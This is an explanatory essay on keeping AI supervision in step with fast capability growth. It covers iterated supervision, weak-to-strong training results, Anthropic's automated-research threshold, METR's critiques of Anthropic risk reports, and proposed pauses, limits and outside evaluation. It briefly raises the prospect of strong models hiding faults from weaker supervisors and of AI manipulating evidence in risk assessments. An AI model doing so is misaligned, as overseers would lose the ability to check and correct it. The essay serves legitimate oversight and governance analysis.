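Paul Christiano, who expects AI to advance in fairly small steps, has proposed a way for supervision to keep up. People begin with a system they trust and use it to help them evaluate a slightly more capable one. If the new system proves trustworthy, it helps them evaluate the next. This way, even when people have to judge a system far above human level, they have help from one almost as capable.

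A weaker supervisor may be good enough, because checking work is often easier than doing it and the supervisor can take longer. If a trusted model needs an hour to check what a stronger one writes in a minute, sixty copies of the trusted model can keep up. In Sunehag's terms, the supervisors would use grind to make up for weaker grasp. This won't always work, since a reviewer who doesn't understand an idea may miss its flaw however long the review takes.

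OpenAI researchers tested part of this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of them wrong. On language tasks, their best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below GPT-4's full ability. Results were much weaker at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The Claude agents in Anthropic's April 2026 project later closed nearly all of a similar gap between a model's performance under weak supervision and its full ability, though the result did not hold cleanly at production scale.

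These experiments show that a strong model can learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor knows. They are much weaker evidence that a weak supervisor could catch a strong model hiding something, because the strong models had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. Anthropic advises AI developers to consider the possibility that AI systems may have manipulated key evidence once AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment.

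Christiano's approach also depends on the size of the steps. If supervisors can judge systems up to one and a half times as capable as themselves, a tenfold jump spans more than five such steps, with no intermediate systems to act as supervisors. A recent jump may have been about that large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts index scores into time horizons and estimates that the horizon rose from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later. METR's figure for an early version of Mythos Preview was only around 16 hours. A supervisor would prepare very differently for a time horizon a third longer than for one seven times as long, and the available tests could not show which increase was right.

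Short rounds cause a different problem, because reviews can fall behind development. Suppose a company builds a new model every week, and each takes two weeks to review. If it reviews one at a time, after twelve weeks it has twelve models and six finished reviews. Reviewing several at once shortens the queue, but Christiano's method uses each model to help judge the next, and model 11 will not have been approved when it is needed to judge model 12. Better models will speed up reviewing too, except for the parts that require human judgement or long observation.

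A learner that passes through several levels in one run can become too capable for its supervisors to oversee, even though no new model has appeared. Its trainers could split the run into shorter rounds by pausing at intermediate levels, testing a saved copy at each, and using the approved copy to help supervise the next round. This would take more time. The saved copy would also share any hidden fault the learner already had, so the trainers would want a second, independently trained system to check the learner as well.

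### Anthropic's threshold

Some AI companies publish frameworks that link safeguards to what their models can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for automated research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

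"Dramatic" here means that the company observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. This threshold is much higher than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the wording in April after readers pointed out that an earlier version could mean either.

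The new rate must be double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

After METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The main argument against this is METR's own caution, reported by Infobae, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case twice that rate could still be less than twice the fastest earlier rate. But the threshold only requires Anthropic to expect a doubling and find it plausible that automation is largely responsible, and METR attributes most of the acceleration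 to AI. Cotra's reading therefore seems slightly stronger. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, the analysis he promised is also meant to cover where the company stands against its policy.

Crossing the threshold would not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to attempt ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one independent outsider has reviewed. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with each developer making a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that even the chief executive could not use them to cause one. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

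Thezvi takes such thresholds seriously but no longer literally, and expects that if a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. A company should be free to correct a badly written rule, but if it can do so just as the rule starts to apply, outsiders can't rely on the rule to predict what the company will do.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

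In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees surveyed could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%. Five at first gave a different answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected to the survey's framing.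 Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that one heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment, progress could speed up enormously even with people still choosing the research direction.

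METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. A model used only inside the company has no such public record.

The second risk report, published in August, disclosed such a model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Thezvi notes that it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. The report covered events only up to 15 July, before Anthropic had finished training Model 3.

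METR, which also read the private version of this report, found in November that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the broadcaster KSL. In May, METR had objected only that the evidence was weak for a conclusion it accepted.

Rules for released models don't necessarily cover models used internally. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose criticisms thezvi lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that a second framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its scaling policy contains no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, that framework places no binding limits on a model while it helps build its successor.

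### Possible measures and their costs

Ord's proposal that companies report their generation times, or how long each round of improvement takes, would place little burden on them. Companies would first have to agree on what counts as a round, since training runs overlap and a harness edit is not comparable to a new model. The reports would be more useful if they also said how much each model contributed to the next. McCandlish worries about giving competitors a roadmap, but a company that learns a rival's rounds take two months doesn't learn how the rival shortened them. METR has recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which might give earlier warning but would also reveal more to competitors.

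A monthly limit on capability gains would restrict the pace directly, but someone would have to choose a scale for measuring them. A limit of two points a month on a general index would have allowed Model 2's 1.5-point gain over Mythos 5, even though Model 2 scored a quarter higher on substituting for researchers. A company learns a model's score only after training it, so it could exceed the limit by accident. It would also have to hold back gains in medicine or teaching that have little to do with AI research.

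Pausing at set capability levels requires a test that still works at those levels, which saturated tests don't. The faster progress is, the more a pause of fixed length slows it. A month's pause after each doubling of capability adds a sixth to the time per doubling if a doubling takes six months, but triples it if a doubling takes two weeks. Supervisors need the pause most when progress is fast, which is also when a competitor gains most by ignoring it.

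A system that keeps learning after release needs repeated tests. If testers trust a result until the system is 20% more capable, a system that gains 5% a week needs a new test about every 26 days, and one that gains 10% a week needs one about every 13 days. Testers should run the tests on a copy, because a system that learns from all its experience would also learn from the test. If thousands of copies learn different jobs and then pool their knowledge, the combined system needs its own test. A company that holds back every update until the tests are finished loses some of the benefit of continual learning.

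Outside evaluators can see evidence that the public can't, but companies set the terms. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review but didn't, and it removed nothing. METR hopes to limit that control to redactions in future. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review for the August report but did not.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the leading companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving them access similar to what employees have. Permanent evaluators could examine each model before its first internal use. METR's investigation took eleven weeks, during which Anthropic finished training at least one new model. But evaluators who work inside a company for years might become less independent, and every company would compete for the same few experts.

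### The case against restrictions

Anthropic makes the best-known argument against pausing alone. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

This is a strong argument against one company pausing on its own, but every company can make it, and if they all act on it, none will pause. It is much weaker against a pause that all the leading developers join. Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only when it is confident its competitors are doing the same. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with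 it.

Restrictions would also delay useful technology. If returns to research diminish quickly, the world would have accepted that delay to prevent an intelligence explosion that would not have happened anyway. A badly designed rule could also make supervision harder. For example, a limit on released models only would give companies a reason to keep their best models internal.

These objections apply mainly to limits and pauses. Reporting and outside evaluation hardly slow anyone down, and they would produce much of the evidence needed to decide whether stricter measures are worth their drawbacks. Reporting and evaluation are therefore worth adopting first, but they can't create more time for testing if rounds become very short.

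The table compares the three routes.

| | System that edits itself | System that helps train the next model | Faster-learning successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Its own harness, notes or weights | The weights of a separate new model | The way a new system learns |
| Time per round | Seconds upwards for a harness, longer for weights | Days or weeks for post-training, months for a model trained from scratch | Unknown for general systems |
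| Stopping points | Only those the designer builds in | After training and before internal use | At the start, and wherever trainers interrupt the learning |
| What a test shows | How one version behaves, until the next edit | How the finished model behaves on similar tasks | How the system behaves at its current level, with little about later ones |
| How aims carry over | Mostly intact after harness edits, less surely after weight changes | Through training data, grades and any weights the new model starts from | Few pass on directly, and most form as it learns |
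| Main uncertainty | Whether gains continue after the easy fixes | Whether each speed-up leads to another | Whether anyone can build one that overtakes leading models |
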